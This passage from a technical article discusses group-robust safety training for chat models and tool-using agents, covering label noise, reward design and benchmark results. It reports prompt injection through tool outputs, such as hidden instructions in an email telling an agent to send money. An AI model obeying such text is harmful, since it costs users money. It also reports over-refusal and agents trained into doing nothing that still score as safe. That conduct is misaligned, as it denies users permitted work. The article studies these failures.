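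Subtracting a reference model's loss removes the floor caused by flipped labels without an estimate of the flip rate. Oren and colleagues correct for difficult topics in a similar way. The developer would train the reference model, measure its loss on held-out examples in each harm category, and update the category weights from the difference between the two models' losses. A category with 20% flipped labels has a loss of 0.50 under both models, so it gets no extra weight.

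The reference model has to perform well on the rare category. An average-loss model that has seen only 50 weapons examples may also have a loss of 1.20 there, and subtracting it would hide the gap that worst-category training should close. A larger model, or one trained on more weapons data, is a better choice. The reference model in DPO doesn't work here because its loss is 0.69 in every category.

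### CompassDPO and group DRO pull in opposite directions

Group DRO increases the influence of high-loss categories, and *CompassDPO* reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. Its first control deals with direction. For a pair with loss $\ell(s)$, it trains on the mixture

$$(1-w)\,\ell(s) + w\,\ell(-s)$$

where $\ell(-s)$ is the loss for the opposite preference. The weight $w$ is zero for most pairs and largest for those with strongly negative margins. The average of $w$ over a batch can't exceed 0.3, and the control starts only after 30% of training, when margins are more meaningful. The other control pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way down to it, and pulls harder on the highest.

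The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 safety preference pairs, after flipping the preference label on some of them at random. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, according to one of the two automated judges. Before this training, the figure was 73.3%.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
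| cDPO (softened labels) | 60.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| rDPO (correction for a known flip rate) | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Dr.DPO (less sensitive to high-loss pairs) | 17.0 | 19.9 | 24.6 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 13.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The two methods that limit the influence of high-loss pairs were far ahead at every noise level, but they had most of that lead even without added flips. The original labels also contain errors, so part of the lead may still come from handling noise. Correcting for the flip rate helped little on this small model. On Llama 3 8B without added flips, however, rDPO cut the unsafe response rate from 26.6% to 6.6%, while Dr.DPO and CompassDPO reached 4.4% and 4.5%.

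These results are averages over all harm types, so they don't show what happens to a rare category, but the method's formulas suggest a risk. A batch of 20 pairs in the running example's proportions has 14 fraud pairs, 5 self-harm pairs and 1 weapons pair. If each pair has its category's mean loss, only the weapons pair has a DPO loss above 0.69, which means its margin is negative. With the default settings, the cap applies in full to the weapons pair early in training, so it has no influence on the model. After the warm-up, its mixing weight $w$ is 1, and the model trains towards the harmful answer. Group DRO would instead give weapons half the total weight after one update with a step size of 1.

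If the weapons pair's label is flipped, CompassDPO is right to suppress the pair, and group DRO reinforces the error. If the label is correct, CompassDPO suppresses the example the model most needs. The loss alone does not distinguish these cases. Harmless look-alikes are also at risk of being treated as mislabeled, because their preferred response is a helpful answer, while in most safety pairs it is a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse can have negative margins on these look-alikes, and the mixing then teaches it to refuse more. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.2 3B, CompassDPO led to more over-refusal than plain DPO but less than Dr.DPO.

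The paper's test of deleting high-loss pairs also suggests that many of them are useful. Deleting them instead of capping them slightly reduced unsafe responses, but worsened general ability and increased over-refusal.

The choice between reducing the influence of high-loss examples and using group DRO therefore depends on why those examples have high losses. Reducing their influence makes sense when the pairs come from annotators who often disagree, the errors are spread across the data, and no category is much smaller than the rest. Group DRO makes sense when people have checked the labels in the high-loss categories and the model still fails there.

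When one category holds most of the weight for a long time, the developer should check its labels by hand. Reading the examples is the most reliable way to find out whether wrong labels are the cause. In the running example, reading the whole weapons category takes an hour or two and would also reveal the 35 fraud examples. In a larger category, a random sample is enough to detect a high error rate. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, 20 random pairs include at least one flipped pair 99% of the time, though measuring the rate accurately takes many more. The sample should be random because the highest-loss pairs contain more errors than the rest. The developer can then correct the sample's labels and recompute the loss on it. If the loss stays high, the category's high weight is justified.

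The two approaches can be combined by capping losses within each category and computing the category weights from the capped losses. In the batch above, a threshold set from weapons pairs alone would leave an ordinary weapons pair uncapped, because its loss is typical for its category. The threshold would still catch a flipped pair if the model handles most weapons requests well. This method needs several examples per category in each batch. If the model fails on only one kind of request in a category, such as explosives, the cap would still remove some of the loss that should raise the category's weight.

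## Tool-using agents and reinforcement learning

An agent's training example is a trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. An annotator can read a chat model's answer in a minute, but a trajectory can run to dozens of steps with the harm in only one of them. Developers therefore have to measure loss, define groups and reward safe behaviour differently for agents than for chat models.

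### One harmful step among many

Suppose an agent reads a mailbox, checks twelve invoices against past orders and pays one from a fraudster. The developer fine-tunes on a corrected version in which the agent holds that payment and asks the user. Of the 4,000 tokens the agent writes, 40 make up the corrected step. If the loss is 3.00 on those 40 and 0.30 on the rest, the mean is 0.33. Teaching the model the right decision would lower the mean only to about 0.30.

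In another category, the tasks are shorter, and the same 40-token decision is part of a 200-token text. With the same losses on the decision tokens and on the other tokens, the mean loss is 0.84. Group DRO would give this category far more weight, although the agent makes the critical decision equally badly in both categories.

Averaging over tokens also distorts the loss within a category. Suppose nine weapons trajectories have 1,000 tokens each and a loss of 0.90, and a tenth has 9,000 tokens and a loss of 0.10. The long trajectory has half the tokens, so the token average is 0.50. Averaging within each trajectory first, then across trajectories, gives 0.82, which better describes a category where nine tasks out of ten go badly.

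That change doesn't help when a decisive step is buried inside a trajectory. Computing the loss only on the decision is a more direct remedy. To test models, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cuts 157 recorded trajectories at the step where the risk first appears, and 54 of them a second time just before the risky action, then asks models to write the next thought and action. The same cut would work for training data. The loss should leave out tool results in any case, because the agent doesn't write them, and training on them would teach the model to reproduce any malicious instructions they contain.

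Long tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step carries an independent 2% risk of harm, an agent finishes 90% of five-step tasks safely but only 67% of twenty-step tasks. A category with long tasks will therefore have a lower safe action rate even if the risk per step is the same. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) addresses this by tracking the agent's safety state from step to step and setting one risk budget for the whole workflow. It weights outcomes by the size of the risk instead of the type of harm, so rare, high-risk outcomes count more than common, low-risk ones.

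### Groups by harm and by source

A single fraud group would mix two kinds of trajectory that can end in the same fraudulent transfer but call for different behavior. In one, the user asks for the transfer, and the agent should refuse. In the other, the user makes an ordinary request, but a web page or email that the agent opens contains hidden instructions to send the money. The agent should then ignore those instructions and finish the user's task.

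In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B and a 14B model against threats from users alone, and then from both users and tools. The table shows scores on two public benchmarks, one of risky user requests (higher is safer) and one of malicious tool outputs (lower is safer).

| Model | Safety training | Risky user requests | Malicious tool outputs |
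|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 15.3 | 36.8 |
| 7B | User threats | 69.9 | 26.7 |
| 7B | User and tool threats | 50.1 | 28.3 |
| 14B | None | 31.9 | 12.4 |
| 14B | User threats | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| 14B | User and tool threats | 43.5 | 3.0 |

On the 14B model, training against malicious users made the agent about four times as vulnerable to malicious tools. Adding tool threats to the training fixed that but halved the user-side score. A worst-group objective should prevent this kind of uneven progress. Sha and colleagues do not report variation between training seeds. The user-side score also rewards an agent for not calling tools, so a high score could reflect either caution or inactivity.

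*ATBench* (2026) labels each unsafe trajectory by where the risk entered (8 categories), how the agent went wrong (14) and what harm followed (10). Annotators label the source as the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe, a rule that is easy to copy. Crossing sources with harms alone gives 80 groups, too many for most data sets. Using three harm categories and two sources gives six groups, or twelve with a matching harmless group for each.

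### Maximizing the lowest reward

In reinforcement learning the agent attempts each task several times, a reward function scores every attempt, or run, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Let $R(\tau)$ be the safety reward of trajectory $\tau$, and let $J_k$ be its expected value on tasks from group $k$. Worst-category training becomes

$$\max_\theta \min_k J_k(\theta) = \max_\theta \min_{q \in \Delta_K} \sum_{k=1}^K q_k J_k(\theta), \qquad J_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in k,\; \tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

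The weights now move towards groups with low reward:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k\, e^{-\eta_q \hat J_k}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{-\eta_q \hat J_j}}$$

where $\hat J_k$ is the average reward over the latest runs. If the reward is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 otherwise, $\hat J_k$ is the measured safe action rate. With rates of 90% on fraud, 80% on self-harm and 50% on weapons, equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41.

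The reward has to be assigned to the trajectory as a whole. If it were an average over steps, with 1 for each safe step and 0 for each harmful one, an agent that took nineteen safe steps and then emptied the user's bank account would receive 0.95.

Training samples the runs anyway, so measuring $\hat J_k$ costs nothing extra. The training loss would be a bad substitute. Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, whose "groups" are sets of runs on the same task and have nothing to do with harm categories. It turns the reward $r_i$ of run $i$ into an advantage,

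$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and raises the probability of runs with a positive advantage. If all eight runs on a task are unsafe, every advantage is zero, and the same is true if all eight are safe. The loss is zero in both cases. Even in a mixed set the advantages add up to zero, so the loss starts at zero before the model has moved. A category where the agent always fails looks the same as one it has mastered.

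*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) identified this problem and updated the weights from rewards instead. Its groups were types of reasoning task, including arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles. The strict worst-task objective still put nearly all the weight on whichever task was worst, and the others stagnated until one of them became the worst. The researchers therefore combined the reward with a measure of how much each task had just improved.

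On nine tasks, Ramesh and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached a worst-task accuracy 16 points above plain group relative policy optimization and 6 points above DAPO, a variant that discards sets of runs with identical rewards, but that setting lowered average accuracy. On a 7-billion-parameter model with a more varied mix of tasks, the lead over DAPO was 12.6 points. Both baselines drew equally from every task, so these are gains over balanced sampling, a comparison missing from much of the work on group DRO for language models. However, the tasks were puzzles whose answers are either right or wrong, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how the method behaves when a program can't verify the reward. A judge model often has to decide whether an agent acted safely.

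The training loss can sometimes be a useful signal. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) updates group weights from a smoothed training loss with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a small test on mathematics problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for the plain algorithm, 37.7% for a standard form of group DRO and 39.6% for the smoothed version. The standard form spread its weight over about 12 groups and the smoothed version over about 24.

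### Eight runs per category

With eight runs in a category at a true safe action rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 points. If three categories all had a true rate of 50%, the lowest of the three measured rates would average about 35%. Getting the standard error down to 5 points takes 100 runs per category, so the weights should respond to many training steps at once and not to the latest one.

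The 18-point standard error is for eight different tasks. Group relative policy optimization runs the same task eight times, and as with repeated answers to one prompt, the extra runs don't average out differences between tasks. If the agent is always safe on half of the tasks and never on the other half, the standard error is 50 points. More tasks with fewer runs each would give better weights, but the algorithm needs several runs of each task so that it can compare them with each other.

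A low safe action rate also starves the category of learning signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that $G$ runs on one prompt contain both safe and unsafe results:

$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a run is safe. For eight runs it is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. If the agent is safe on 50% of fraud runs and 1% of weapons runs, and the developer samples both categories equally, weapons supplies only about 7% of the prompts that teach the model anything. Raising the category weight doesn't help with the rest, because a gradient of zero stays zero whatever the weight.

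Ramesh and colleagues keep drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of useful ones, but at $p = 0.01$ that takes about 13 prompts for each useful one. The Beacon method of Chen and colleagues adds a supervised loss on a safe reference answer for every harmful prompt, so training still pushes the model toward safe answers when all its own runs are unsafe. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe runs on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%, but it also raised over-refusal from 10.2% to 14.4%. These experiments used chat models without tools, but the formula applies equally to agents.

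### The agent that does nothing

An agent that never calls a tool takes no harmful action, so its safe action rate is 100%. Training can produce such agents by accident. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety training on four agent-safety benchmarks and also measured whether the agents could still call functions correctly. Each cell gives the average risk score (lower is safer), then the function-calling accuracy.

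| Model | Before training | DPO | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 / 83.7 | 37.6 / 60.7 | 15.9 / 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 / 85.3 | 11.8 / 0.2 | 24.8 / 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 / 68.4 | 6.9 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

The two agents with the lowest risk scores in the table were broken. Most of their outputs were repetitive text or contained no tool call. Loye and colleagues excluded both agents from the ranking after two more training seeds failed in the same way.

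Including matching harmless tasks in each category discourages an agent from refusing everything, as harmless look-alikes do for chat models, provided that the agent is rewarded for completing them. An agent that refuses everything then has a lowest reward of 0, while one that acts safely on 80% of harmful tasks and completes 80% of harmless ones has a lowest reward of 0.8.

The two kinds of reward need comparable scales, just as category losses do when some categories are harder to predict. If no model of a given size completes more than 60% of the harmless tasks, the developer can subtract the completion rate the same model reaches without safety training from its completion rate during training.

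Shang and colleagues matched scenarios more strictly. For each one, they wrote a version in which the agent can safely do what the user wants and a version in which it can't. In the safe version of a smart-home task, for example, an agent told to switch devices off can leave the refrigerator and the security camera on. Refusing this version would be over-refusal, while carrying out the request in the other would be unsafe. Because both versions have the same goal and tools, an agent can't score well on both by reacting to the topic alone.

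Recent safety training by reinforcement learning often gives harmful and harmless prompts different rewards. Sha and colleagues use four rules:

| Situation | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Harmless request | A valid tool call, without asking for confirmation |
| Sensitive request, such as deleting files | Asking the user first, then acting only on a yes |
| Malicious request | A refusal and no tool call |
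| Malicious tool output | Warning the user and waiting for confirmation |

Even so, the 14B model's accuracy on a public function-calling test fell from 95.5% to 67.3%. The paper calls the loss of general ability insignificant, which seems inconsistent with that drop.

Loye and colleagues adapted these rules as a baseline. Their method, RUBAS, checks tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness separately for each task, mostly with small programs. Breaking a strict requirement triggers a penalty for that part of the score, so good behaviour elsewhere can't fully make up for it. On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS had an average risk score of 15.9, compared with 24.2 for the baseline, with similar function-calling accuracy.

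For chat models, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that rewarding harmlessness on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless prompts gave a better tradeoff than using a single preference reward for all prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and uses a judge model to score refusals on the benign prompts.

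Beacon shows how much it can matter to reward harmful and benign prompts differently. On harmful prompts, its reward is a safety score. On benign prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the mean of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores, so a safe but useless answer gets a low reward. A second component keeps the model close to its original behaviour on benign prompts only. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal was 14.4% with neither component, 6.6% with the split reward, 7.8% with the second component and 1.2% with both. The unsafe-answer figures from the same comparison are less reliable. The paper's average safety error includes over-refusal as one of four benchmarks, so the 14.4% alone would add 3.6 points to the average, but the table reports an average of 2.36 for that version.

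*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores every output for safety and helpfulness instead of sorting prompts into harmful and harmless. A safe alternative can count as helpful when a direct answer would break the rules. This suits ambiguous requests, which a binary label misclassifies about half the time. However, a worst-category objective would use that label to track over-refusal, so a developer would still need it for testing.

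Separate rewards reduce the conflict between safety and helpfulness but don't remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that cover every harm category in the developer's policy and include harmless, gray-area and harmful prompts. During reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next training stage partly reversed both changes. If the percentages compound, refusal of harmful requests rose by about 3.5% overall, and compliance with harmless ones fell by about 1.6%.

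### Safe action rates by category

Most published comparisons of agents by harm category test models that had no special agent training. *SABER* (2026) reports results on SafeToolBench, which sums nine kinds of risk into a score. Property damage and offensive or biased content were the hardest categories. Physical injury was the safest category, at least for a single agent, and every category was riskier with several agents.

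Shang and colleagues found larger differences by situation. The leading commercial models acted unsafely on 5–7% of tasks that had a safe path and 27–40% of those without one. For general open-weight models, the rates were 12–22% and 58–83%. When they rewrote scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe.

Differences of this size can create a false gap between categories, just as uneven mixes of harmful and harmless prompts can distort comparisons of refusal rates. A developer should therefore use the same share of tasks with a safe path in every category before comparing them.

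Test sets for agents are also small. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) uses ToolEmu, which has 144 test cases in nine risk categories, or 16 per category. Four unsafe results out of 16 give a 95% interval of 10% to 50% for the unsafe rate. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) runs 356 tasks with real tools and breaks results down by risk category, user intent and tool, so its subgroups also get small quickly.

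Studies of safety training tend to report results by benchmark or by source of threat. The findings of Loye and colleagues show why a breakdown is necessary. On Qwen3-14B, RUBAS cut the average risk score by more than half and compliance with openly malicious requests from 57.8 to 0, but it cut the success rate of one type of injected instruction only from 99% to 78%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, that rate was 69.5% before training and 69.8% after, while the average improved by 9 points.

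### An experiment on harm categories

No published study appears to have applied group DRO or group-robust DPO to harm categories in agent trajectories, though a direct test would need no new method. The closest studies either define groups of puzzles or mathematics problems, or train on several threats without adaptive weights.

The tasks would cover four kinds of harm (financial loss, privacy breach, data loss and physical harm) from two sources (malicious users and instructions hidden in tool outputs). Each of the eight combinations would have harmful tasks and matching harmless ones, making 16 groups. The largest harm category in the training data should be at least ten times the size of the smallest, because otherwise balanced sampling and average-reward training are nearly the same.

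Four versions of the training would start from the same model and use the same rewards and number of runs:

1. Sampling tasks in proportion to the data.
2. Sampling every group equally.
3. Updating group weights from measured reward, with half of the total weight spread equally over the groups to prevent a collapse onto one.
4. Fixing the weights at the averages that version 3 reached.

Version 4 tests whether the weights need to adapt during training or whether a good fixed setting is enough.

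Five training seeds per version make 20 models. If the worst group's safe action rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, five seeds per version are enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. With a standard deviation of 17 points, as in the least stable results of the dialect filter, detecting the same difference would take about 45 seeds per version. A pilot with a few seeds should therefore come first.

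The developer would test each model on 200 new tasks per group, or 3,200 in total, in a simulated environment where programs can check most actions. It would report the safe action rate for each harmful group and the completion rate for each harmless one, with uncertainty intervals, and the share of trajectories that contain no tool call. It would use separate development tasks to identify the worst group. Adaptive weights would be worth their extra complexity if version 3 had a higher safe action rate on that group than versions 2 and 4, by more than the variation between seeds, and completed as many harmless tasks.
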